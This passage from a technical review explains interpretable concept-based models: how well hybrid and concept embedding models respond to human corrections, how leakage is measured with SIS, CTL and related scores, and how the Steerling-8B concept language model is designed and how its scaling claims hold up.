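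Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the hybrid used concepts the same way as the independent bottleneck, by comparing each species' five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the intervention loss shared 2.01 with the independent bottleneck.

This is good evidence that the loss moves weight onto the named concepts, but it does not show that they determine most of the answer. The 500 unlabelled units could still have a large combined effect through smaller weights. Their values are also unconstrained, so a small weight may multiply a large number.

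The benefit also appeared on other datasets, including AwA2 with its short concept list, CUB with all 312 attributes, and CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically labelled concepts. Another test used SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. With so few examples, the unlabelled units could memorise individual training images, so Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions that randomly switched off 75% of those units at a time.

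In a concept embedding model, random interventions during training usually give each concept a 25% chance of receiving its true value at each step. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as an approximation to the intervention loss, which teaches the label predictor to handle a fully corrected list of concepts. But random interventions teach it to handle partly corrected lists. With 22 concepts, an average of 5.5 receive their true values, and the chance that all 22 do is about one in 18 trillion.

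The methods also have different effects in hybrids. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random interventions to the other models in their 2022 comparison, including the hybrid, and did not see the improvement they had seen in concept embedding models. The intervention loss, however, did make large hybrids correctable.

### Correcting only some concepts

A person is unlikely to check dozens of concepts for every image. Under Verghese and colleagues' theorem, a correction can do unlimited harm, so they also measured how often corrections raise trained models' average test loss, and by how much.

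The first experiments used small hybrids trained on artificial data, in which five concepts had labels and between two and 15 did not. With only five named concepts, the experiments could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which to make them. In hybrids trained without an intervention loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. Giving the missing concepts more influence over the answer increased the share of harmful orders and the harm from correcting all five concepts, but not the worst harm from correcting only some of them.

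For the main experiment, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts from CUB's original 312 attributes. Some lists were more informative than others, leaving between 60% and 86% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved, as estimated with a linear classifier. Each hybrid had 50 named units and 32 unlabelled ones, and the researchers corrected its concepts in 512 random orders.

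In models trained without an intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the test loss by an average of 0.0198. With the intervention loss, correcting them lowered the test loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the corrections made so far had still done harm at one or more points. Neither the intervention loss nor the ordinary task loss prepares the label predictor for a mix of true concept values and the model's mistakes.

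Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

Here S is the set of concepts already corrected, i is the next one, and ℓ is the task loss after those corrections. The term is zero when the next correction helps or has no effect. Checking every possible correction would take too long, so training samples five for each batch of images. The term adjusts the unlabelled units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

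| Result on CUB | Intervention loss only | Intervention loss and monotonicity term |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Worst rise in test loss during partial correction | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy before correction | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept predictions | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The monotonicity term cuts the worst rise by about 93% and lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. Concept error stays slightly above 0.141, the error of models trained with neither term.

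The harm was common but small. A rise of 0.0054 in this loss is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 80% to about 79.6%. Verghese and colleagues counted any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful, so the 91.2% figure measures only how often harm occurred. These are averages over 2,374 test images, so there could still be large errors on individual birds.

Correcting all 50 concepts helped even less. One likely reason is that these labels describe individual photographs and include crowdworkers' mistakes, whereas the cleaned labels in the other CUB experiments identify species much more reliably. The models may also have relied little on their named concepts. If a label predictor ignored those concepts entirely, correcting them would never do harm, and its monotonicity penalty would be zero. A low harm score is therefore reassuring only if corrections also improve the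 answer.

Less complete lists were modestly associated with more harm on all three measures. An increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness was associated with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful orders, 0.13 in the harm from full correction and 0.08 in the worst partial harm.

The experiment may overestimate how often people's corrections would cause harm, because it corrects attributes one at a time in random order, whereas a person who reports the wing colour would normally correct all the wing-colour attributes at once. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their partly corrected lists are implausible. They also did not test training with random interventions, which exposes the label predictor to partly corrected lists in a different way.

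### Corrections on unfamiliar images

A corrected concept may be right even when the image is too noisy for the network to interpret. For example, a doctor might recognise a bone spur in a grainy x-ray and enter it by hand. But the unlabelled part still depends on the grainy image, and its values may be unlike any the label predictor was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) call the resulting damage "leakage poisoning" in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

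Researchers added "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to test images and then corrected the concepts. Once every concept was correct, an ordinary soft bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because nothing from the image remained in its concept layer. A concept embedding model was still much less accurate on noisy images, because even its corrected vectors are computed from the noisy image.

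Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. If it does worse, the information it uses beyond those concepts is reducing its accuracy. Existing models designed for incomplete lists, including hybrids and concept embedding models, often fell below this standard on noisy images.

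Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use the extra information only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept a "true" and a "false" vector that are the same for every image, then adds an image-specific part to each:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂)) × image-specific part

H(p̂) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the model's prediction for that concept. A probability of 0.99 keeps 92% of the image-specific part, a probability of 0.9 keeps 53%, and a probability of 0.5 removes it. The method works because concept predictions tend to become less certain on noisy images. Training also drops image-specific parts at random and includes a task loss calculated from only the true concepts and the fixed vectors, so the label predictor learns to predict labels without them.

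On noisy images from the short AwA2 list, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of a concept embedding model and up to about 41% higher than that of IntCEM, a version of that model trained on simulated corrections. Training on corrections therefore does not fully prevent leakage poisoning when the training images are all clean. MixCEM met the minimum standard on most tasks, but not on CIFAR-10 or, briefly, on a face-recognition task.

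The protection lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly, with MixCEM at most about two points below the concept embedding model. Without human help, MixCEM is still not robust. On the short CUB list, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy before any concepts were corrected from 74.5% to 29.7% for MixCEM and from 74.4% to 24.1% for the concept embedding model.

The same problem can arise without noise. In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB, the background predicts the species during training but not at test time. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM scored more than ten points above IntCEM on images with uninformative backgrounds, probably because its extra information depended less on the background.

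When a task's set of concepts is incomplete, MixCEM does not always regain its clean-image accuracy, even after a person corrects every concept. It also depends on that person being able to recognise the concepts, so an image too degraded for an expert to read can still lead to a wrong answer.

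## Measures of how far a prediction depends on the unlabelled part

A hybrid model can respond well to corrections and still need its unlabelled part for many of its answers. Researchers have proposed several scores to measure this dependence. One counts the answers that change when the unlabelled part is removed, while others measure extra information in the named units or overlap between the two parts. A model can therefore do perfectly on one score and badly on another.

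### Counting changed answers

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run each hybrid in two modes. In default mode, the unlabelled part, which they call the side-channel, takes its usual value for the image. In bottleneck mode, it takes a value that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. Any difference between the answers for two images must then come from the named concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer:

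SIS = P(default answer = bottleneck answer)

Here is the calculation for five invented photographs:

| Photograph | True species | Default mode | Bottleneck mode | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardinal | Cardinal | Cardinal | Yes |
| 2 | Cardinal | Cardinal | Tanager | No |
| 3 | Tanager | Tanager | Tanager | Yes |
| 4 | Tanager | Cardinal | Cardinal | Yes |
| 5 | Tanager | Cardinal | Tanager | No |

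The modes agree on three of the five photographs, so the SIS is 60%. Each mode names three birds correctly, so comparing their accuracies would suggest that the side-channel had no effect, even though it changes two answers. A real test needs far more images. With 1,000 images, the inequality that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, rather than the two points in their example.

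The lowest possible score depends on the task. If a model ignores its named concepts, bottleneck mode gives the same answer for every image. On a yes-or-no task where default mode predicts "yes" for 80% of images, the SIS could still be 80%. On a task with 200 equally common species, it would be about 0.5%.

Havasi and colleagues' way of removing the unlabelled part is more lenient, because it samples new values for the latent bits based on the named concepts. Suppose a linear label predictor puts all its weight on one unlabelled unit, and the concepts determine that unit's value. Replacing the unit with a prediction from the concepts leaves the model's answers unchanged, even though a person reading the weights can't tell how the concepts affect those answers. In bottleneck mode, the same model would give the same answer for every input.

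### Training for a higher score

Debot and Marra also turn the comparison into a training penalty:

L = L_Y + αL_C + β · D(default, bottleneck)

D measures how much the two modes' answer probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses probabilities because a count of matching answers does not respond to small changes in the model's weights, so it gives no useful gradient for training.

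They tested five designs on two datasets, with β between 0 and 5. In CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from the remaining facial attributes, which are not sufficient for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits. The concepts were the values of the two digits, which determine the sum.

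All five designs had low scores when trained only for accuracy. They included concept embedding models, an ordinary concept-plus-residual model and two models that use the side-channel to choose or write logical rules. Even on MNIST-Addition, where they did not need the side-channel, models with flexible label predictors relied on it. With the penalty, these models reached high accuracy while barely using the side-channel.

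The trade-off was much worse for models with simple label predictors. On MNIST-Addition, these models were either very accurate and entirely dependent on the side-channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. For instance, a linear predictor cannot compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true" from the concepts alone, but it can if the side-channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". A low SIS can therefore result from a label predictor that is too simple, even when no concept is missing. When Debot and Marra gave one of the rule-based models better rules, taken from a decision tree, its accuracy and SIS were both nearly perfect.

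On CelebA, the most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. This loss of 0.19 points is small because Debot and Marra picked the regularised model for its accuracy. Stronger penalties raised the SIS further but reduced accuracy more. For the "young" task, the penalty moved much of the weight from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair.

Some of that cost is unavoidable when concepts are missing. Every image that default mode gets right and bottleneck mode gets wrong is a changed answer, so

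default accuracy − bottleneck accuracy ≤ 1 − SIS

On the short AwA2 list, the true concepts identify 76.2% of the animals, and Marcou and colleagues' hybrid identifies 91.8%. A hybrid with that accuracy can have an SIS much above 84% only if its named units leak.

### Extra information in the named units

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage into the named units themselves. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a predicted concept ĉᵢ and its true label cᵢ reveal about the answer:

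CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;Y) − I(cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the true value of "red wing" matches it 75% of the time. The true value then provides 0.19 bits of information about the answer. If the predicted value matches the answer 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and the CTL is the difference, 0.34. If the predicted value provides less information than the true value, the CTL is zero, because that indicates poor concept learning, not leakage.

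The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It rises when two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their labels do. Both scores are averages over the whole model, so they can stay low even when many small leaks add up to a large effect on the answer.

Parisini and colleagues checked the scores on soft and logit bottleneck models trained on artificial data. They corrected every concept and recorded how far each model's accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The table gives the correlation between that shortfall and each score. The last column covers an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' units.

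| Data | Relationship between concepts | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular | Strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes | None | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes | Strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes | None | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes | Strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL correlates more strongly with the shortfall than the older score does on all six datasets, and more strongly than ICL does on three. It accounts for between 29% and 71% of the variation in the shortfall, so it is a useful warning but not a substitute for testing corrections. It also detects problems that accuracy misses. Two models of the 3D shapes both predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but their leakage scores differed, and after full correction one lost nothing while the other lost 67 points.

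These experiments also suggest that the label predictor is a cause of leakage. Making the task too complicated for a linear predictor increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, much as it increases reliance on the side-channel in Debot and Marra's models. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine.

For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues had to drop the comparison with the true labels, because mutual information estimates for a single bit and a long vector are not comparable. They found that the vectors grouped by answer at every training setting they tried, and concluded that these models are not interpretable.

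A vector can hold information that the label predictor does not use. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a task about fictional robots in which 40% of the test robots had kinds of feet that never appeared in training. The listed concepts did not distinguish pointy from flat feet of these kinds. A separate classifier trained on the concept embedding model's vectors for those robots recovered the foot shape 99% of the time, while one trained on the familiar robots did so only 30% to 90% of the time. The model itself made little use of this information.

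Skirzyński and colleagues also tested more directly whether leaked information affects the answer. They "corrected" each model with its own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any loss of accuracy must come from information that rounding or the switch to corrected inputs removes. When CLIP or a language model had supplied the concepts, accuracy fell about as much as it did with true concept values. For a standard bottleneck on concepts labelled by CLIP, true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

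### Separating the residual from the concepts

An earlier benchmark looked at overlap between the named concepts and the residual. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways of reducing it:

- **Whitening** rescales and rotates the concept and residual values together during training so that they become less correlated.
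- **A correlation penalty** adds the squared covariances between concepts and residual units to the loss.
- **A mutual-information penalty** trains a second network to predict the residual from the concepts. The penalty is high when this network fits an image's own residual better than residuals from other images.

The first two address only linear relationships, while the third can also detect nonlinear ones. Zabounidis and colleagues then tested each model with true concepts, with concepts from another image chosen at random, and with a random residual. In their version of CIFAR-100, the named concepts are 20 broad categories, each containing five of the 100 classes. CUB has its complete list of concepts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

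| Dataset | Method | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Correlation | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| CUB | None | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| CUB | Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| CUB | Correlation | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
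| CUB | Mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

On CUB, whitening and the mutual-information penalty look equally good when the concepts are true. With random concepts, the whitened model still classifies 60% of the birds correctly, so it must get most of those answers from the residual. A strict bottleneck's accuracy falls to 2% in the same test. The model trained with the mutual-information penalty still classifies 19% correctly, so the penalty does not fully separate the concepts from the residual.

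That penalty lowers accuracy by three points on CUB and five on the knee x-rays, but does not lower it on CIFAR-100. The correlation penalty does not lower accuracy on any of these datasets, and whitening lowers it by at most one point, but both are less effective.

Zabounidis and colleagues then checked which measure of overlap better predicts accuracy after correction. With eight to 32 residual units on CIFAR-100, mutual information accounts for 79% to 88% of the variation in this accuracy between models, and correlation for at most 13%. On CUB, neither is consistently better. The comparison may be biased towards mutual information, because the penalty in the most successful method uses the same kind of estimator as the measure.

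### Switching off the side-channel

CREAM, the model from Kalampalikis and colleagues, randomly switches off its whole side-channel during training. It loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy in per cent. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, and the CelebA task is to tell whether a person is smiling.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | CREAM | CREAM built without side-channel | Concept importance |
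|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7 | 92.4 | 57.1 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 0.94 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 74.9 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 0.96 |
| CelebA, 7 concepts | 78.1 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 0.98 |

Concept importance is the concepts' share of the total reduction in prediction error. The concepts' contribution is the average of how much they reduce the error when added before the side-channel and when added after it. Kalampalikis and colleagues want the share to be above 0.5, and it is for all four models.

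The first row shows how lenient that standard can be. The eight concepts describe T-shirts, pullovers and shirts identically, and do the same for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, so predictions from the true concepts alone can be at most 60% accurate. By the inequality above, a model with 92.4% accuracy has an SIS of at most about 68%. The concepts get 80% of the credit even though the side-channel decides roughly a third of the answers.

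Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits of information, and the concepts supply 2.37 of them by narrowing the choice to a group. But for six of the ten classes, the side-channel determines which class within the group the model predicts.

Dropout allows this because it does not penalise using the side-channel when it is on. On the short FashionMNIST list, accuracy stayed at the ordinary network's level even when training switched the side-channel off 99% of the time. When Debot and Marra added the same kind of dropout to a residual model on CelebA, its SIS rose only as far as it could without hurting accuracy, while their own penalty raised it further.

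### Where the scores disagree

The differences are easy to see in the earlier two-bit example, where the named property C is a red wing and the missing property U is a crest. Every model in the table below predicts C correctly, and the last two columns compare C with the unlabelled part.

| Model | Accuracy | SIS | CTL | Strongest correlation | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck with C only | 50% | 100% | 0 | – | – |
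| Soft bottleneck that hides U in the unit for C | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | – | – |
| Hybrid with U as its free unit | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Hybrid that uses only free copies of C and U | 100% | 25% | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| The same hybrid with a disguised copy of C | 100% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The disguised copy is 0 when the wing is red and randomly 1 or −1 when it is not. It determines C completely but has no linear correlation with it.

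The soft bottleneck has a perfect SIS because it has no side-channel to disable, even though its concept values can carry extra information. In practice, a version of CREAM with no side-channel and no expert limits on which concepts can affect which classes reached 90.3% on the short FashionMNIST list, about 30 points more than the true concepts allow. Debot and Marra avoid this problem by rounding their concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that a language model's concept contribution also becomes perfect by construction when its residual is removed.

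CTL has the opposite weakness. It is zero for the hybrids that ignore their named unit, because that unit contains no information it should not. In the robot experiments, one design predicts the answer directly from its encoding of the image until someone corrects a concept. On concepts labelled by CLIP, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after corrections to at most one concept per robot. A leakage score for its concept values would reveal little about how it reached its first answer.

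The hybrid with U as its free unit is the most contentious case. It uses the named concept and adds only what is missing, which fits Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage, but its SIS is just 50%. Debot and Marra count this as a drawback because nobody has tied the free unit to a meaning people understand. SIS is therefore a poor guide for a designer who accepts some unlabelled information and only wants to stop the model from bypassing its concepts. Replacing the concepts with random values, as in Zabounidis and colleagues' benchmark, is a better test. It would make this hybrid wrong whenever the substituted value of C differed from the true one, but would not affect the hybrids that rely on copies.

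Independence between the concepts and the side-channel is not always desirable. One of Debot and Marra's rule-based models uses its side-channel to choose which logical rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, a side-channel independent of them carries no information useful for choosing a rule, and accuracy falls sharply.

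## An eight-billion-parameter language model with both kinds of concept

Most of the hybrid models described so far are fairly small classifiers. *Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, introduced a language model with a similar design and about eight billion parameters. It has 33,732 named concepts, 101,196 discovered features and a residual. Together, the concepts and features supply 87.6% of the magnitude of the model's output scores, but this figure does not separate their contributions. Guide Labs describes the loss in capability as a small, fixed offset. Its experiments support a modest loss in smaller models but do not measure the loss at eight billion parameters.

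### Splitting the hidden state

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a hidden state, h, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes this list to a linear output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first term, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each named concept. Each direction has 4,096 numbers, and its weight is the concept's activation, a value between 0 and 1 computed by a small network called a head. A second head computes û from the discovered features in the same way. The residual is the remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û.

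The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y splits exactly into three terms, like the cardinal's score in the earlier example. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the split as

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y holds the output layer's weights for that token, and each concept or feature again has its own contribution. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". In the finished model, at most 32 named concepts and 128 discovered features are active at a time, so a full account of one score has up to 160 terms plus the residual, and four-fifths of those terms can be unlabelled.

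Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it fills in hidden tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next token from left to right. The concept layer does not depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs also tested it in left-to-right models.

In an earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) left out the residual and gave the output layer only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. With the residual included, the three parts add up to the original hidden state. The split therefore doesn't restrict what the model can compute, and only training can push the model to use the concepts.

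### Labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs needed concept labels for its whole training corpus, which was far too large for people to annotate. Its labelling system, Atlas, works in three stages:

1. A language model reads 44 million short passages and writes about 500 million free-form tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. Atlas groups similar tags, discards incoherent groups, names the rest and merges near-duplicates. This produces the list of 33,732 concepts.
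3. A separate model learns to assign these concepts to new text and labels the corpus.

The names therefore come from language models. In a small study, people rated how well names fitted the words most typical of each concept. They gave at least four out of five to 79% of Atlas's names, compared with 63% of names written by other people. This supports the naming method, but Guide Labs notes that it does not validate every concept.

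*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Sun and colleagues (2025), uses much narrower lists of concepts, which ChatGPT defined for individual datasets, including two of reviews. For AG News, the concepts are categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Such a list can contain almost everything needed to sort news articles by topic, but predicting the next word of ordinary text takes more than any list of topics contains. A general language model therefore needs an unlabelled part, however long its list is.

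### Four losses and a supply of true labels

The training objective adds four losses with equal weight:

- **The language loss** measures the error in predicting the hidden tokens from h̄.
- **The concept loss** measures the error in predicting the concept labels.
- **The reconstruction loss** is the squared difference between û and h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the named part built from the true labels. It trains the discovered features to represent what the named concepts leave out.
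- **The independence penalty** is the sum of squared covariances between the numbers in k̂ and those in û.

A label covers a whole passage, which averages about 110 tokens, and does not show which tokens express the concept. The concept loss therefore compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − activation at each token)

If a passage had only three tokens, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this probability would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. One strong activation is enough to satisfy the label, so the model can place it anywhere in the passage.

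The reconstruction loss and the independence penalty adjust only the head that computes the discovered features, so they do not directly train the rest of the network to organise its hidden states around the named concepts.

Early in training, both heads make poor predictions, so Guide Labs often replaces k̂ with k̂_true before it reaches the output layer. The probability of replacement starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining and then stays there. The discovered features have no labels, so their replacement is h − k̂_true, the target of the reconstruction loss. The probability of this replacement also falls from 1 to 0.5, but over all of pretraining. A shorter final stage, called mid-training, phases out the remaining replacements so that the model learns to work with its own predictions, as it must after training.

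Replacing the named part also limits leakage, because the language loss cannot train extra information into activations that the output layer does not receive. But when the model makes both replacements, they add up to h, so at the start of pretraining the output layer receives the same hidden state as in an ordinary language model, and the concepts do not influence its predictions.

The true labels also limit the named part because each label applies to a whole passage. k̂_true is therefore the same at every position, like the named part of the protein model described earlier. A finance label can make "stock" more likely throughout the passage, but it cannot help the model choose between "stock" and "market" at a particular point. The model's own named activations can vary from token to token, but the concept loss does not require them to vary in any particular way.

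### What the small-scale tests changed

Guide Labs chose several parts of the design by changing one setting at a time in smaller models. The backbone, the part of the network that computes the hidden states, had 1.5 billion parameters in these models, and they trained on about 30 billion tokens. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, with four options per question. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a named concept's name fits the tokens it promotes most.

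| Change | Effect on capability | Effect on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Five discovered features per named concept instead of three | No gain | No gain |
| Compressing the discovered features' directions about 15-fold | None | Concept contribution falls from about 0.90 to 0.80 |
| Removing the residual | HellaSwag accuracy falls from about 0.36 to 0.31 | Concept contribution rises to 1 by construction |
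| Phasing out true labels during pretraining | None | Alignment is about 2.6 instead of 3.7 |

The first two results are probably connected. A full table of directions for the discovered features would contain 101,196 × 4,096 numbers, or about 414 million. Guide Labs replaces it with two smaller tables, 101,196 × 256 and 256 × 4,096, which together contain about 27 million. Every discovered feature's direction is then a mixture of the same 256 base directions, so û can vary in at most 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, and raising the number of features from 101,196 to 168,660 doesn't change that limit. Anything that the named concepts and these 256 dimensions cannot represent has to go into the residual, which would explain why compression lowers concept contribution.

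Removing the residual reduced capability the most. The HellaSwag score fell from 0.36 to 0.31, which is nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing (0.25). Guide Labs kept the residual for this reason. But the models in this test already used compressed directions, so the loss may come partly from having only 256 dimensions for everything without a name. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues had compared models with and without concepts at three sizes. Their concept models had no residual in the sum, but their accuracy on five benchmarks stayed close to that of the models without concepts.

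Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished Steerling-8B and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the larger loss in the smaller model, which never had a residual during training. Steerling-8B had one, but it was switched off at random during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so the model was also trained to work without it.

True labels affected whether the language model's named directions matched their names, but not how well the model performed. Capability tests alone would therefore not have revealed a mismatch.

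### The cost of each head

For d numbers in the hidden state, n named concepts, m discovered features and R base directions, the number of multiplications per token is 2dn for the named head and 2dR + Rm for the discovered one. In Steerling-8B, d is 4,096 and R is 256, which gives

named head: 2 × 4,096 × 33,732 ≈ 276 million

discovered head: 2 × 4,096 × 256 + 256 × 101,196 ≈ 28 million

A named concept therefore requires 8,192 multiplications per token and a discovered feature only about 277, because the discovered head is compressed. Without compression, the discovered head would require about 829 million multiplications per token, three times as many as the named head, because it has three times as many units.

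The two formulas also differ in how they count the step that multiplies directions by their activations. The formula for the named head includes all 33,732 directions, although the finished model uses only 32 at a time. The formula for the discovered head leaves out most of the equivalent step because so few features are active. Counting this step the same way for both heads reduces the gap from about ten to one to about five to one.

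Based on the total training compute that Guide Labs reports, the two heads account for about 3% of the model's computation per token. Their share of the parameters falls as the backbone grows, because the list of concepts stays the same length. The concept layer makes up 89% of a model with a backbone of about 10 million parameters, but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. These figures exclude the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens, which only the named concepts require.

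### The claim of a fixed offset

Guide Labs trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without concepts to measure how concepts affect capability. For each of several computing budgets, it looked for the model size with the lowest loss. It then fitted a power law, lowest loss = a × C^α, where C is the amount of computation. A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation increases.

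| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The percentage gap in loss between concept models and ordinary ones shrinks as computation increases over the tested range. At the estimated values of α, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss of the concept models, relative to ordinary ones, by about 2% for left-to-right models and 4% for diffusion models. If the gap were fixed, α would be the same with and without concepts, but the 90% confidence intervals for the two values do not overlap for either type of model.

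Guide Labs cautions against extending this trend, which looks even better than the claim, because the smallest models devote most of their parameters to a concept list that is too long for them. This raises their loss and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it otherwise would. The same problem affects a second fit, which includes a minimum loss that no amount of computation can reduce. That fit puts the minimum at 1.94 for diffusion models with concepts and 2.66 for those without, which would mean that concepts eventually make a model much better. But the data hardly constrain the 1.94 figure, whose 90% interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47 in the August 2026 version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

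The training budgets are also small. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the concept models used between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two groups can be compared directly over only about a tenfold range. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest budget for the smaller concept models.

Guide Labs tested its forecast on Steerling-8B. The second fit predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had 12% more equally likely tokens to choose from than predicted. The simple power law predicted 2.25, which was much too low. The second fit suggests that concept models improve fairly predictably with size, but it compares a concept model only with smaller concept models. Measuring the offset at this size would require a version of Steerling-8B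 with the same data and training but no concepts. The largest paired models in the scaling study have a backbone of 5.7 billion parameters.

For Steerling-8B itself, Guide Labs instead compares average scores on seven benchmarks with those of other organisations' models:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
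| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models in the table, roughly the gap Guide Labs reports. It beats two models that used about twice as much computation. But LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, also used about twice as much and scores ten points higher. After both models were trained to follow instructions, LLaDA led by 21 points on a different set of six benchmarks, 54.7 to 33.6.

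Concepts may not be the reason for the difference in scores. Late in pretraining, Guide Labs hid too many tokens at once, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training on better data raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. Because the models differ in so many ways, the table can show that a concept model is usable, but not how much the concepts reduce its capability.

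### What a concept contribution of 0.876 measures

Concept contribution compares the sizes of the three terms in a token's score:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Its average over unseen text rose from 0.62 early in pretraining to 0.85 at the end and 0.876 after mid-training. Instruction training raised it further.

The formula counts named concepts and discovered features together, so the contribution is 90% whether the named, discovered and residual terms are 8, 1 and 1 or 1, 8 and 1. In the second case, only a tenth of the total comes from concepts whose names a person can read. The score of 0.876 therefore limits the residual's share but sets no minimum for the named concepts' share.

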